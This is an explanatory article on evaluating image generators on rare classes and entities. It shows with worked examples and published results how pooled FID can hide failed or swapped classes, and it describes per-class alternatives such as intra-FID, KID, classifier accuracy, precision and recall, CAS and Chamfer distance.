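*TaxaAdapter* included 5,000 species with a single training image each, but it gives no accuracy for them because one picture is too few to train a reliable classifier. It reports FID instead, and the adapter again did best, with 32.19 against 89.87 for FLUX.1-dev. FLUX.1-dev had almost the same FID, 90.09, on the 500 species with enough pictures for a classifier, so its score seems to depend more on the general look of the images than on whether they show the right species.

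### Named characters and other entities

The best recent source on named characters and other specific things is SearchGen-Bench, a test that Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught*. They analysed 20,840 prompts from a working image-generation service and found 31,537 distinct entities, such as characters, people, flags and events. Of these, 93.1 percent appeared in only one prompt. Even a fairly well-known character might appear just once in a sample this small, so the figure shows how varied the requests are, not how rare each entity is in training data.

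They then used templates and language models to write new prompts about such entities, with 751 set aside for testing. One prompt is for a picture of Jingliu, a character from the video game *Honkai: Star Rail*, with her ice sword, and another is for the mascot of the 2025 Osaka Expo. An automatic judge scores each image from 0 to 100, using questions written for that prompt. For a picture of the Chinese celebrity Yang Chaoyue working in a field in the 1970s, the judge checks whether her face is recognisable and whether her hoe is the traditional kind. It also scores general qualities such as sharpness and composition, which helps distinguish missing knowledge from poor drawing.

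The leading open models scored between 21 and 28, at most half the score of the best commercial system. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models mostly lack knowledge of what they are asked to draw, since they render scenes well in other tests. But the prompts were written to expose gaps in knowledge, so the scores don't show how often ordinary requests fail. The scores also combine results for entities that were rare in the training data, entities that appeared only after training ended, and other tasks such as drawing accurate charts.

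Broader tests can miss these failures. On the world-knowledge questions in *UniGenBench++* (2025), Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 97.47 and Imagen 4.0 scored 96.36. Scores this high leave almost no room to distinguish the best models, and the test can't reveal problems with entities it doesn't include.

The newest commercial models still fail many difficult prompts of other kinds. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), which tests world knowledge and abilities such as spatial reasoning and precise counting, Nano Banana Pro scored 23.9 under strict marking. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.9, or 33.0 when a strong language model rewrote the prompts first. The gains came mainly from prompts that required calculation or accurate text, so they aren't evidence that rewriting solves the problem of rare names. Rewriting could still help with a rare name by adding a description of what the name refers to.

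A model may also fail to draw a character because its developer has blocked the request. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 image generators on 201 celebrities, fictional characters and logos. All 11 commercial models refused some requests. A test of rare characters should therefore count refusals separately from bad drawings, especially since developers may block famous characters more often than obscure ones.

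### Rare combinations of common things

A banana-shaped car is rare in a different way from an ocarina, because bananas and cars are both common in training data but pictures that combine them like this are not. Samuel et al. and Udandarao et al. counted single concepts, which would class both bananas and cars as common. The piano and submarine experiment described earlier tested this kind of combination.

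*ADAPT* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested image generators on RareBench, a set of prompts for unusual combinations, with the language model GPT-4o scoring the images. Stable Diffusion 3 scored 61.5 out of 100 and FLUX scored 57.9. An earlier method called R2F raised Stable Diffusion 3's score to 75.7 without further training. For a prompt such as "a hairy frog", R2F uses GPT-4o to generate a related prompt for something more common, such as "a hairy animal". The image generator alternates between the two prompts during the early denoising steps, then uses only the frog prompt.

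ADAPT refines this idea and scored 83.1. It uses the generator's own attention values, which show how strongly each word is affecting the image, to decide when to stop using the common prompt. It also isolates what is special about the rare prompt. If f and r are the vectors that represent the common and rare prompts, it computes

d = r − (f · r / ‖f‖²) · f

This subtracts the part of r that points in the same direction as f. For example, if f = (1, 0) and r = (0.8, 0.6), then d = (0, 0.6). ADAPT adds a scaled version of d to the common prompt's vector, which strengthens the unusual part of the request while keeping the rest.

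GPT-4o both helped write the prompts and judged the results, which might favour these methods. Even so, a gain of more than 20 points without new training suggests that the generator could already draw the parts and mainly needed help combining them. Rearranging the prompt is less likely to work for an ocarina. If the training data included no ocarinas, a rearranged prompt can't supply the shape, although a detailed description or a reference photograph might.

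## How can a good overall score hide a failed class?

An overall score such as FID can be excellent even when a model fails completely on one class. A class that makes up 1 percent of the images has little weight in statistics computed from all of them, and FID also pools the images without using their class labels.

### A class with 1 percent of the data

Suppose a single number describes each image, and the real data has two classes. The common class has 99 percent of the images, and its numbers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0, 1). The rare class has the other 1 percent, and its numbers follow N(3, 1). Suppose also that a model has learned the common class perfectly, but when a user asks for the rare class, it always returns a sample from the common class.

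For the rare class alone, the means differ by 3 and the standard deviations are equal, so the one-feature version of the FID formula gives

(0 − 3)² + (1 − 1)² = 9

The overall distance depends on the mean and standard deviation of the pooled real data:

mean = 0.99 · 0 + 0.01 · 3 = 0.03

variance = 1 + 0.99 · 0.01 · 3² = 1.0891

standard deviation = √1.0891 = 1.0436

In the variance, the 1 comes from the spread within each class and the rest from the gap between the two class averages. The model's samples have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the overall distance is

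(0 − 0.03)² + (1 − 1.0436)² = 0.0009 + 0.0019 = 0.0028

The pooled distance is about 3,200 times smaller than the rare class's distance of 9. Averaging the class distances by share, without pooling, gives 0.99 · 0 + 0.01 · 9 = 0.09. So the rare class's low weight reduces 9 to 0.09, and pooling reduces it by another factor of 32. A macro average, which weights both classes equally, would be 4.5.

As the class becomes rarer, the pooled score falls faster than the class's share. For a small class, the shift in the mean and the change in the standard deviation are both roughly proportional to the share, and the formula squares them. The rare class's own distance is 9 in every row of this table.

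| Share of the rare class | Average weighted by share | Overall distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.5 | 2.89 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.21 |
| 1% | 0.09 | 0.0028 |
| 0.1% | 0.009 | 0.00003 |

FID uses 2,048 features instead of one, so real scores may be more sensitive than this. If a feature hardly varies outside the rare class, losing that class changes the overall distance roughly in proportion to the class's share of the data, rather than the square of that share.

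Sampling noise makes a small change harder to notice. In the example, two sets of 1,000 samples from the same distribution would differ by about 0.003 on average, which is as much as the missing class adds. Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *The Fault in Our Metrics* by comparing random subsets of ImageNet's training images with the full set of 1.2 million. A subset of 10,000 had an FID of 4.13 and one of 50,000 had 0.85, although every image was real.

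### Swapped labels

Because FID ignores labels, a model can get every request wrong and still have a perfect score. Suppose a model draws flawless airplanes and trucks but returns a truck for every airplane request and an airplane for every truck request. If the evaluator requests equal numbers of each, the pool still contains the right images, so FID is as good as for a model that makes no mistakes. The same is true if the model shuffles all ten CIFAR-10 classes.

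A good overall score can hide a swap between two classes only if they are equally common in the test. In the 99-to-1 example, a model that swapped the two classes would fill the pool with members of the rare class, and the overall distance would be about 8.6.

Benny, Galanti and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation Metrics for Conditional Image Generation*, simulated the problem with real MNIST digits. They shuffled the labels of a growing share of the images but kept each class the same size. FID stayed constant, while their label-based versions of FID got worse.

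They also found a trained model with nearly this fault. On CIFAR-10, two GANs, ACGAN and SGAN, had similar FIDs of 4.23 and 4.46. (These scores use a different recognition network and scale, so they can't be compared with FIDs from other studies.) A classifier recognised the requested class in 75 percent of ACGAN's images but only 11 percent of SGAN's. A model that ignored the label would get about 10 percent. SGAN wasn't designed to take a class label, so Benny and colleagues had modified it to accept one.

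Twenty human raters scored how well the images matched their class, and gave ACGAN 8.0 out of 10 and SGAN 2.5. They also scored image quality, and gave ACGAN 7.5 and SGAN 5.3. The models' similar FIDs hid both differences.

### Why overall FID is optimistic

Benny and colleagues proposed two scores that use the labels. The within-class score, WCFID, is the average of the per-class FIDs, weighted by each class's share. The between-class score, BCFID, applies the FID formula to the class averages, as if every image were identical to the average of its class. They proved that

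FID ≤ BCFID + WCFID

provided that each class has the same share of the real and generated data.

In the 99-to-1 example, WCFID is 0.09, as calculated above. For BCFID, the real class averages are 0 and 3, while the model's are both 0. The real averages have a mean of 0.03 and a variance of 0.0891, so BCFID is 0.0009 + 0.0891 = 0.09. By the theorem, the overall distance is therefore at most 0.18. The actual distance is 0.0028, far below that limit.

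As in the example, the proof relies on splitting the total covariance into the covariance within classes and the covariance between class averages. FID uses only the total, so errors in the two parts can offset each other.

When the overall FID is bad, at least one of the two parts must be bad, but either part can also be bad when the overall FID is good. This is why Benny and colleagues call the overall FID an optimistic evaluation of a conditional model. The theorem doesn't give the size of the gap between the overall FID and the sum of the two parts. That sum was 12.1 for ACGAN and 29.4 for SGAN, although their overall FIDs were almost equal.

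The definition of the Fréchet distance explains this more intuitively. It pairs generated samples with real ones so that the average squared distance between partners is as small as possible. A per-class score allows only pairs from the same class, but pooling the classes also allows a generated airplane to be paired with a real truck. Allowing more pairings can't raise the minimum. This argument also gives a tighter limit than the theorem, because it bounds the overall FID by WCFID alone.

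### Variety within a class

Pooling can also hide a class whose images are too alike or too varied. Benny and colleagues illustrate this with two classes that form rings around the same centre. Their radii don't quite work, because they averaged standard deviations instead of variances, but other radii do. Suppose the two classes are equally common, and the real rings have radii of 1 and 8 while the generated ones have radii of 4 and 7. A ring of radius R has a variance of R²/2 in each direction, and 1² + 8² = 4² + 7² = 65, so the pooled means and covariances are identical and the overall distance is zero.

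The class distances are (4 − 1)² = 9 for the inner ring and (8 − 7)² = 1 for the outer ring. The model spreads the inner class too widely and the outer class too narrowly, and the errors cancel. A classifier wouldn't reveal the problem either, because a circle of radius 5.5 separates the classes perfectly in both sets.

*Multiclass non-Adversarial Image Synthesis with Application to Classification from Very Small Sample* (Winter and Weinshall, 2020) shows a similar effect with images. Its generator represents each CIFAR-10 class as a cluster of codes and turns each code into an image. Winter and Weinshall made one set of images from codes near the centre of each cluster, so that the images in a class looked alike, and another from codes spread across the cluster. The two sets had nearly the same FID, but a classifier trained on the more uniform set was clearly less accurate on real photographs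 than one trained on the more varied set.

FID fits a single Gaussian to all the images, but the pooled covariance still includes the variation within classes. If every class became more uniform and nothing else changed, FID should get worse. They therefore go too far in concluding from the single Gaussian that FID can't capture variety within classes. Something else may also have changed in their experiment. For example, codes near the centre of a cluster may produce clearer images, which would improve FID and offset the loss of variety.

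A simulation by Benny and colleagues avoids this problem by using only real digits. They repeatedly discarded a third of the images available for a class, until fewer than 2 percent remained, and drew 100 images from each class at every stage. FID responded to the loss of variety, but when only some classes had collapsed, it responded less than WCFID.

A slight loss of variety may not affect FID at all. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) moved features from real CIFAR-10 images 5 percent closer to the overall average, then tested how often FID could distinguish 200 of these from 200 unaltered ones. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, it did so in 8 percent of trials. In another test with 2,500 images, shrinking the spread by 10 percent even improved FID slightly, from 19.50 to 19.43.

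### Uneven quality in leading models

Models with very good FIDs still draw some classes badly. In *Images Speak Louder Than Scores* (August 2025), Shao, Zhu and colleagues examined three strong ImageNet generators, DiT-XL/2, SiT-XL/2 and VAR-d30. Their FIDs were 2.27, 2.15 and 1.97, close to the 1.78 for real photographs on the same test. The researchers then generated 50 images of each class and rated them with Q-Align, an AI model that judges image quality. Real photographs averaged 2.60, while the three generators averaged between 2.30 and 2.35. The researchers consider a difference of 0.1 noticeable.

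Class averages varied widely. Images generally looked natural above 2.5, were often blurred or distorted below 2.0, and were inconsistent in quality in between. Espresso makers were among the weak classes. DiT-XL/2 scored about 2.0 on them at a typical guidance setting and no more than 2.12 at any setting the researchers tried.

Q-Align doesn't compare generated images with real photographs, so a low rating might only mean that the real photographs of a class are poor too. That doesn't explain the low rating for espresso makers, whose real photographs scored 2.77. Q-Align also doesn't check whether an image shows the requested object, so a sharp picture of the wrong object could still score well.

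Vashist and colleagues found that image quality varied by class in two newer generators, iMF-XL/2 and Drifting-L, which have FIDs of 1.48 and 1.24. They generated 1,000 images per class and measured each image's distance from the nearest real image of that class. Both models generated much better cheeseburgers than hot-air balloons. Drifting-L had the better FID, but it did worse than iMF-XL/2 on every class shown in the comparison and on every other overall measure the researchers used.

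ImageNet's classes are roughly equal in size, so rarity probably doesn't explain these differences, but the results still show that a model can have a good FID and generate some classes poorly. FID can also differ from human judgments of whole models. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* reports a large experiment in which people judged how realistic generated images looked, and no existing metric correlated strongly with their judgments.

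### Which real images to compare with

The reference images determine how much weight each class gets in the overall score. *Collapse by Conditioning* (Shahbazi, Danelljan and colleagues, 2022) describes the common practice of generating classes in the same proportions as the training data. This makes no difference to the weights if the training data is balanced. If the training data and reference images are both long-tailed, a class that was rare in training is also rare in the test.

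Researchers who study long-tailed generation often use balanced reference images instead. *Improving GANs for Long-Tailed Data through Group Spectral Regularization* (2022) trained GANs on unbalanced data but computed FID against 10,000 held-out images split evenly among the classes, so that every class would count equally. The 99-to-1 example shows how much this changes the result.

| Real reference images | Generated images requested | Perfect model | Model that fails on the rare class |
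|---|---|---|---|
| 99% common, 1% rare | 99% common, 1% rare | 0 | 0.0028 |
| Half of each | Half of each | 0 | 2.89 |
| Half of each | 99% common, 1% rare | 2.74 | 2.89 |

When the generated and reference images are both balanced, the same failure produces a distance about 1,000 times larger. In the last row, where only the reference images are balanced, the perfect model scores almost as badly as the failed one because most of the distance comes from the mismatch in class proportions. This can happen with unconditional models, since the evaluator can't choose which classes they generate. A bad score against balanced data therefore doesn't show that an unconditional model generates rare classes badly.

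Balancing helps less when there are many classes. It gives trucks a tenth of the weight in CIFAR-10, but it would give espresso makers only a thousandth in ImageNet. It also doesn't catch swapped labels, because with equal numbers of every class, a model can shuffle its labels without changing its FID.

Other properties of the reference set matter besides its class proportions. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) studied Stable Diffusion 1.5 with different numbers of denoising steps. More steps improved ImageReward, an automatic score meant to reflect human preferences. They made FID worse when the reference set was COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, but improved it with some other reference sets.

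### When the overall score does move

FID responds strongly when a large part of the data is missing. Vashist and colleagues showed this with sets of 50,000 real ImageNet photographs, so poor image quality could not affect the score. In one experiment they removed whole classes; in another they kept all thousand classes but gave 100 of them a growing share of the images. They compared every set with a balanced sample of ImageNet.

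| Change to the set | FID |
|---|---|
| None | 0.76 |
| 500 classes left | 7.80 |
| 250 classes left | 17.66 |
| 100 classes left | 35.46 |
| 100 classes have 20% of the images | 1.32 |
| 100 classes have 50% of the images | 7.72 |
| 100 classes have 90% of the images | 26.64 |

In the last row, each favoured class has 81 times as many images as each of the others. When they removed classes, they removed at least half, which is far more than one failed class in a thousand. For comparison, they measured an FID of 6.67 for BigGAN, an older GAN that covers all thousand classes but draws them less well.

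Chen's tests similarly show that FID detects missing classes well when they make up a fifth or a half of the data. When Chen removed two of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, FID detected the change in 93 percent of trials with 200 images per set. It detected the removal of 100 of the 200 classes in Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, in 94 percent of trials. FID was the best of the eight scores compared on both tasks.

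The overall score also worsens when every class fails at once. Shahbazi and colleagues trained a GAN on 20 kinds of carnivore with 100 images each. Without labels, it generated varied animals and had an FID of 23. With labels, it generated nearly identical images within each class, and FID rose to 100. The average per-class FID was even higher, at 139, partly because the reference images for the per-class test included many photographs that the model hadn't trained on.

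The choice of reference images helps to explain why FID revealed the damage in the CIFAR experiments. Qin and colleagues compared the output with balanced data, which gives the five rarest classes of CIFAR10-LT half of the weight, even though they have only 7 percent of the training images at a hundredfold imbalance. Khorram and colleagues used the naturally unequal training images as the reference for iNaturalist, and the overall FID stayed low even though the rarest species scored about three times worse.

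Even when FID rises, it doesn't show what went wrong. In experiments by Vashist and colleagues, an image set missing 500 classes scored 7.80, and a set that included every class but had half of its images in 100 of them scored 7.72.

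## How is a generator scored class by class?

To score a generator class by class, the evaluator requests images of one class, compares them only with real images of that class, and repeats this for every other class. Because the score for trucks includes no airplanes, good airplane images can't hide a failure on trucks.

### The procedure

The evaluator first lists the classes and the number of training images in each. These counts are exact for CIFAR10-LT but must be estimated for a model trained on web data, for example by counting class names in captions. Fixing the list before seeing any results prevents anyone from dropping a class because it scored badly.

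The test also needs real images that the model didn't train on, since copying would otherwise go unnoticed and is most likely in rare classes. Benny and colleagues used CIFAR-10's separate test set, which has 1,000 photographs per class, and ImageNet's 50 validation photographs per class. When a class is naturally rare, holding out images for testing leaves even fewer for training.

The model then generates the same number of images for every class, with the same guidance and the same number of denoising steps. If the evaluator instead requested 50,000 images in the proportions of CIFAR10-LT, about 20,000 would be airplanes and 200 would be trucks. The number of real images should also be the same for every class, because several of the scores below change with the number of images even when image quality stays the same.

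Evaluators should score a second batch of real images the same way as the generated ones. This baseline gives the score a perfect model would get on each class, which differs because some classes vary more or are harder to recognise. On the scale Benny and colleagues used, real ImageNet photographs scored 0.11 with all classes pooled but averaged 4.15 class by class, largely because each class had only 50 images. Without the baseline, a reader might mistake 4.15 for serious failure.

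The evaluator then plots each class's score against the logarithm of its training count. A logarithmic axis spaces the ten classes of CIFAR10-LT evenly, whereas on a linear axis the classes with 50, 83 and 139 images would nearly overlap. The slope is the change in score for each tenfold increase in training images. If the evaluator also has a model trained on balanced data, plotting the difference between the two models' scores for each class is better, because it removes most of the effect of some classes being harder to generate.

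Graphs of a thousand per-class scores are hard to compare, so the evaluator also groups the classes into frequency bands and averages the scores within each. Bands of more than 100, 20 to 100, and fewer than 20 training images would divide CIFAR100-LT into 35, 35 and 30 classes. The macro average, which weights every class equally, gives a single score for the whole model. Benny and colleagues consider this average and one weighted by class share both valid, depending on the purpose, but warn that a few bad classes can drag down the macro average.

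Each figure needs a margin of error. If a share p of n generated images pass some check, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

If half of 100 images pass, the standard error of the pass rate is 5 percentage points. With 1,000 images, it is 1.6. For scores that aren't simple proportions, the evaluator can generate several batches and report how much the score varies between them. The average for a frequency band also needs a margin of error for the choice of classes. The band of common iNaturalist species in the Stable Diffusion test had only seven species, so its average might have been quite different with another seven, no matter how many images of each the model generated.

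Chance can make the lowest-scoring classes look worse than they are. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 80 percent on each of 1,000 classes, and the test uses 50 images per class. The lowest-scoring class would typically get about 60 percent by chance alone. Generating new images for the lowest-scoring classes and reporting only the new scores removes this effect.

Training adds variation that more images can't remove. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi et al., 2019) reports that the FID of a face generator often varied by up to 14 percent between consecutive training snapshots. A difference of a few percent between two models on one class therefore means little unless it recurs across snapshots or, better, across separate training runs.

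### Per-class FID

The most direct method is to apply the FID formula to one class at a time, with means and covariances computed from only that class's images. Miyato and Koyama (2018), in *cGANs with Projection Discriminator*, averaged these scores over the classes of ImageNet and called the result intra-FID. Their GAN scored 103.1, and 92.4 after longer training.

Estimating a covariance matrix for 2,048 features takes a lot of images. *Label-Noise Robust Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) compared 5,000 generated images of each CIFAR-10 class with all the training images of that class. It didn't do this for CIFAR-100, on the grounds that the calculation needs more than 2,048 real images per class. For ImageNet, with 50 images per class, Benny and colleagues picked 50 of the 2,048 features at random, computed FID on those alone, repeated this 100 times and averaged the results.

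When Benny and colleagues ranked ImageNet's classes by this score for BigGAN, the images in the worst classes didn't resemble the requested object. Digital clocks scored badly because the model kept generating nearly the same clock.

Like the overall score, per-class FID doesn't show whether a class's images look wrong or are too alike. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared versions of a generator that produced only human faces, in effect a single class. Two versions had almost equal FIDs, although one produced good faces with limited variety and nearly all of the other's faces were poor.

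### Kernel Inception Distance

The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) uses the same features as FID but compares images in pairs. Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying MMD GANs*, proposed it with this measure of similarity between two images:

k(x, y) = (x · y / d + 1)³

Here x and y are the images' feature vectors and d is the number of features. For s generated images x_1 to x_s and s real images y_1 to y_s of one class, the score is

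KID = [Σ k(x_i, x_j) + Σ k(y_i, y_j)] / (s(s − 1)) − 2 · Σ k(x_i, y_j) / s²

The two sums in square brackets leave out comparisons of an image with itself. The formula adds the average similarity between two different generated images to the average similarity between two different real ones, then subtracts twice the average similarity between a generated image and a real one. If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages differ only by chance, and the result is close to zero.

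Suppose there is only one feature, half of the real tulips have the value 1 and half have −1, and every generated tulip has the value 0. The generated tulips have the right average but no variety. Two real tulips have a similarity of 8 if their values match and 0 if they don't, so their average similarity is 4. Any pair that includes a generated tulip has a similarity of 1. KID is therefore 4 + 1 − 2 = 3.

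KID doesn't assume that the features follow a Gaussian distribution. It also compares their skewness, so it can detect a lopsided distribution that FID would miss. It is useful for rare classes mainly because its estimate is right on average even for small samples, unlike FID's. Bińkowski and colleagues recommend computing it on fairly small random subsets and averaging the results, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of images. The spread of scores across subsets also gives a usable margin of error.

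A class's KID score can be slightly negative. *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026), which uses KID to judge computer-generated microscope images, explains that this is normal for an unbiased estimate and that values near zero mean no detectable difference. It also notes that KID with a cubic formula compares distributions only up to their third-order statistics, so a low score doesn't guarantee that the generated images cover all the variety in the real ones. Like FID, KID combines fidelity and diversity in one number.

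### Recognition by an outside classifier

Many readers will find a percentage easier to interpret. An evaluator can train a classifier on real images, show it the generated ones, and compute

accuracy for class c = images of class c that the classifier labels c / images of class c generated

*Label-Noise Robust Generative Adversarial Networks* calls this measure GAN-test. The tests of Stable Diffusion on rare objects and species used the same method. The scoring stage requires no real images, a hundred generated images per class are enough for a usable result, and swapped labels show up immediately.

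Recognition accuracy doesn't reveal a lack of variety or copied training images. High accuracy doesn't guarantee good images, because the requested class only has to score slightly higher than the others. Benny and colleagues tested InfoGAN, a GAN that trains without labels and forms its own categories, which they then matched to the real classes. On CIFAR-10, a classifier recognised 66 percent of InfoGAN's images, close to the 70 percent for a GAN trained with labels. But InfoGAN's average per-class FID was about twice as high (14.6 against 7.1), and human raters scored its image quality at 4.1 out of 10, against 7.6 for the other GAN.

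Accuracy can also be low for a class that the model generates well. BigGAN's images of notebook computers and monitors were among the worst classes by accuracy, though Benny and colleagues thought they looked better than the worst classes by FID. The classifier had trouble telling the two apart. Running it on real images of notebook computers would show how much of the error comes from the classifier.

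### Exact checks

Some requests have one correct answer that a program can verify. In the ChineseWord test, the score for a Chinese character is the share of images in which a text recogniser reads exactly the requested character.

The number of images per class determines what such a test can measure. If a model draws each character once, its score for a character is either 0 or 100 percent, which is little evidence of how reliably it writes that character. The score for a whole tier is still precise. With one image per character, Qwen-Image's 6.48 percent on 1,605 rare characters would have a standard error of 0.6 points.

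A text recogniser ignores everything except the text, so a model could get a perfect score by writing every character correctly in the same typeface on the same blackboard. The recogniser must also be reliable on rare characters, which the evaluator can check by running it on correctly rendered examples of them.

### Per-class precision and recall

Precision and recall give fidelity and diversity a number each. In the version by Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, the program draws a ball around every real image in feature space. The radius is the distance from that image to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other real images, usually with k = 3. Together, the balls approximate the region that real images occupy. The program does the same for an equal number of generated images. Then

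precision = generated images inside at least one real image's ball / all generated images

recall = real images inside at least one generated image's ball / all real images

Precision is low if many generated images look unlike any real image. Recall is low if many real images have no similar generated image. Comparing only the real and generated images of one class gives the precision and recall for that class.

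Kynkäänniemi and colleagues computed FID, precision and recall for several ImageNet classes generated by BigGAN, using all the training photographs of each class. Lemons and broccoli had good FIDs and high precision but very low recall, so the model had missed much of their variety. Real lemons look much alike, so even a model that draws only one kind stays fairly close to the real distribution, and its FID stays low. Some classes that are harder to draw, such as those with human faces, had lower precision but higher recall. Ranking these classes by FID alone would have hidden the low recall for lemons.

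The collapsed GAN that Shahbazi and colleagues trained on 20 kinds of carnivore is a more extreme case. Its average class precision was 0.75 and its recall was 0.0. Changing the training to prevent the collapse raised recall to 0.12 and lowered the average per-class FID from 139 to 30, but precision fell slightly, to 0.73.

That 0.75 also looks too high, since Shahbazi and colleagues describe the collapsed model's images as unrealistic and obviously flawed. Vashist and colleagues argue that the balls are often too large, so an image far from every real one can still fall inside a ball and count as fully realistic. When they added increasing amounts of noise to 5,000 web images, precision and recall stayed at 1.00 even when the damage was plainly visible. The scores also depend heavily on k. For one recent model, changing k from 1 to 3 raised precision from 0.52 to 0.78 and recall from 0.44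 to 0.70, so scores from two studies are comparable only if both used the same k.

### Training a classifier on generated images

Ravuri and Vinyals, in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models* (2019), reversed the recognition test. They trained a classifier on generated images only, then tested it on real ones. If a generator has captured what real balloons look like, a classifier that has seen only its balloons should recognise real ones about as well as a classifier that learned from photographs. They call the resulting accuracy the Classification Accuracy Score (CAS):

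CAS for class c = real test images of class c that the classifier labels c / real test images of class c

Other researchers had already used the idea on smaller problems, under names such as GAN-train. Ravuri and Vinyals applied it to leading models on all of ImageNet and used the per-class scores to find specific failures.

In one experiment, researchers replaced every image in the ImageNet training set with a generated image of the same class. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, for 90 passes through the generated images and tested it on the real validation photographs. They did this to compare BigGAN-deep, one of the best GANs of the time, with VQ-VAE-2, a model that compresses images into codes and learns to generate new codes. Top-1 accuracy counts a prediction as correct only if the classifier's first guess is right, while top-5 accuracy counts it if any of the first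 five guesses is right.

| Images used to train the classifier | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.09% | 91.47% | 2.47 |
| BigGAN-deep | 42.65% | 65.92% | 11.78 |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 54.83% | 77.59% | 38.05 |

Replacing the photographs with BigGAN-deep's images cut top-1 accuracy by 42 percent of its original value and top-5 accuracy by 28 percent. VQ-VAE-2 had a far worse FID but produced a better classifier. At a lower resolution, a third model, HAM, also produced a better classifier than BigGAN-deep, with top-1 accuracy of 54 percent against 41 percent, despite its worse FID of 46.05 against 4.22.

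Splitting accuracy by class exposed failures that nobody had reported before. The classifier trained on BigGAN-deep images recognised none of the real photographs in four classes (hot-air balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners and spatulas). With 50 photographs per class, a score of zero means the true accuracy is probably below 6 percent. Six classes, including red foxes and strawberries, scored slightly higher than they did with a classifier trained on real images. VQ-VAE-2 had no class at zero and did better than BigGAN-deep on 88 percent of classes. Rarity didn't cause these failures in ImageNet, but the same per-class scoring works on long-tailed data.

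Unlike recognition accuracy, CAS falls when images are too alike. BigGAN-deep's truncation setting makes images clearer but less varied by restricting the random input to a narrow range. At the strongest truncation that Ravuri and Vinyals tried, the images had a higher Inception Score than real photographs (339 against 332), so a recognition network could label them very easily. But a classifier trained on them labelled only 5 percent of real photographs correctly, because it had learned one typical view of each object and couldn't recognise the others.

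CAS is also less sensitive than FID to small differences that don't affect an image's content. Ravuri and Vinyals compressed and restored the ImageNet photographs with VQ-VAE-2, which left them looking almost unchanged. The restored photographs had an FID of 8.69, worse than the 7.42 of BigGAN-deep at its best setting for FID. But a classifier trained on them reached 69.9 percent top-1 accuracy, against 39.1 percent for one trained on BigGAN-deep's images at that setting.

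Ravuri and Vinyals list several ways a poor model can get a good score. A generator that mixes perfect images with meaningless noise may still train a good classifier, because the real test set contains no such noise. A generator that memorises its training set will match the result for real data. With long-tailed data, the choice of baseline can expose memorisation. A model that copies its five pictures of worms gives the classifier only those five to learn from, so that classifier should fall well short of one trained on the full 500.

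A low class score can also have more than one cause. The generated spatulas may be malformed or too similar to one another, or the generated images of another class may look so much like spatulas that the classifier confuses the two. The method is slower than the others because it trains a new classifier for each generator. In 2019, one test took about 10 hours and cost $15. Benny and colleagues add that different generators may suit different classifier settings, which could bias the comparison.

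### Chamfer distance

In November 2026, Vashist and colleagues proposed a score that keeps fidelity and diversity separate without using balls. The Chamfer distance, which comes from the study of three-dimensional shapes, is an average of distances between nearest neighbours. For two sets of images P and Q, it is

d(P, Q) = average over every x in P of the mean distance from x to its K nearest images in Q

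Distances are between feature vectors, and K is usually 1. If P is the set of generated images and Q the set of real ones, the result is Chamfer-Fidelity, which is low if every generated image is close to a real one. Swapping P and Q gives Chamfer-Coverage, which is low if every real image is close to a generated one.

For example, suppose the real images of a class have the feature values 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the generated ones have 1, 2, 2 and 3. Every generated image matches a real one exactly, so Chamfer-Fidelity is 0. Three of the real images also have an exact match, but the one at 10 is 7 away from the nearest generated image, and it alone accounts for the Chamfer-Coverage of 7/4 = 1.75.

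Because the score is an average over images, an evaluator can split it by class by averaging each class's distances separately. The search for the nearest image must stay within the class, or the score would miss a model that swapped two labels. The evaluator can also sort the real images by distance and look at the ones the model covers worst. Vashist and colleagues did this for four models together, averaging each photograph's distance across the models to find real images that none of them could reproduce well.

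They also scored the altered sets of real ImageNet photographs described earlier. When 100 of the thousand classes made up 90 percent of the images, Chamfer-Coverage worsened from 10.09 to 11.14, while recall wrongly improved from 0.71 to 0.74. Cutting the set to 100 classes worsened Chamfer-Coverage to 12.99. Chamfer-Fidelity hardly changed in either test, as expected, since every image was still a real photograph. In the test with noisy web images, Chamfer-Fidelity rose steadily from 31.4 to 35.0, while precision stayed at 1.00.

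Vashist and colleagues then compared trained models, including iMF-XL/2 and Drifting-L, which both generate an image in a single step instead of many rounds of denoising. All the scores in this table except FID use features from DINOv2, a newer recognition network.

| | iMF-XL/2 | Drifting-L | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 1.48 | 1.24 | lower |
| Fréchet distance, DINOv2 features | 138.65 | 213.14 | lower |
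| Precision | 0.20 | 0.13 | higher |
| Recall | 0.33 | 0.31 | higher |
| Chamfer-Fidelity | 61.67 | 68.96 | lower |
| Chamfer-Coverage | 54.47 | 57.05 | lower |

Drifting-L's Chamfer-Fidelity is 7.3 points worse and its Chamfer-Coverage 2.6 points worse, which suggests that its main weakness is the look of individual images. Both gaps are far larger than the variation between repeated batches, which was about 0.1 point.

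Splitting Chamfer-Fidelity by class shows the gap between cheeseburgers and hot-air balloons described earlier. Seven years before, BigGAN-deep scored zero on balloons and three other classes in a completely different test. But part of the gap could come from the photographs, because if real balloon pictures vary more than real cheeseburger pictures, even a perfect model's balloons would lie farther from their nearest real neighbours. Measuring the distance between held-out photographs and the reference set would settle this, but the published comparison doesn't include it.

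Both directions of the score also depend on how many images are searched. When real ImageNet photographs were used in place of generated images, increasing their number from 10,000 to 50,000 improved Chamfer-Coverage from 10.57 to 9.56. Comparing common and rare classes therefore requires the same number of generated images and the same number of real images for each class. Vashist and colleagues drew their reference images from the training set, so a model that copied those photographs would get a Chamfer-Fidelity of zero.

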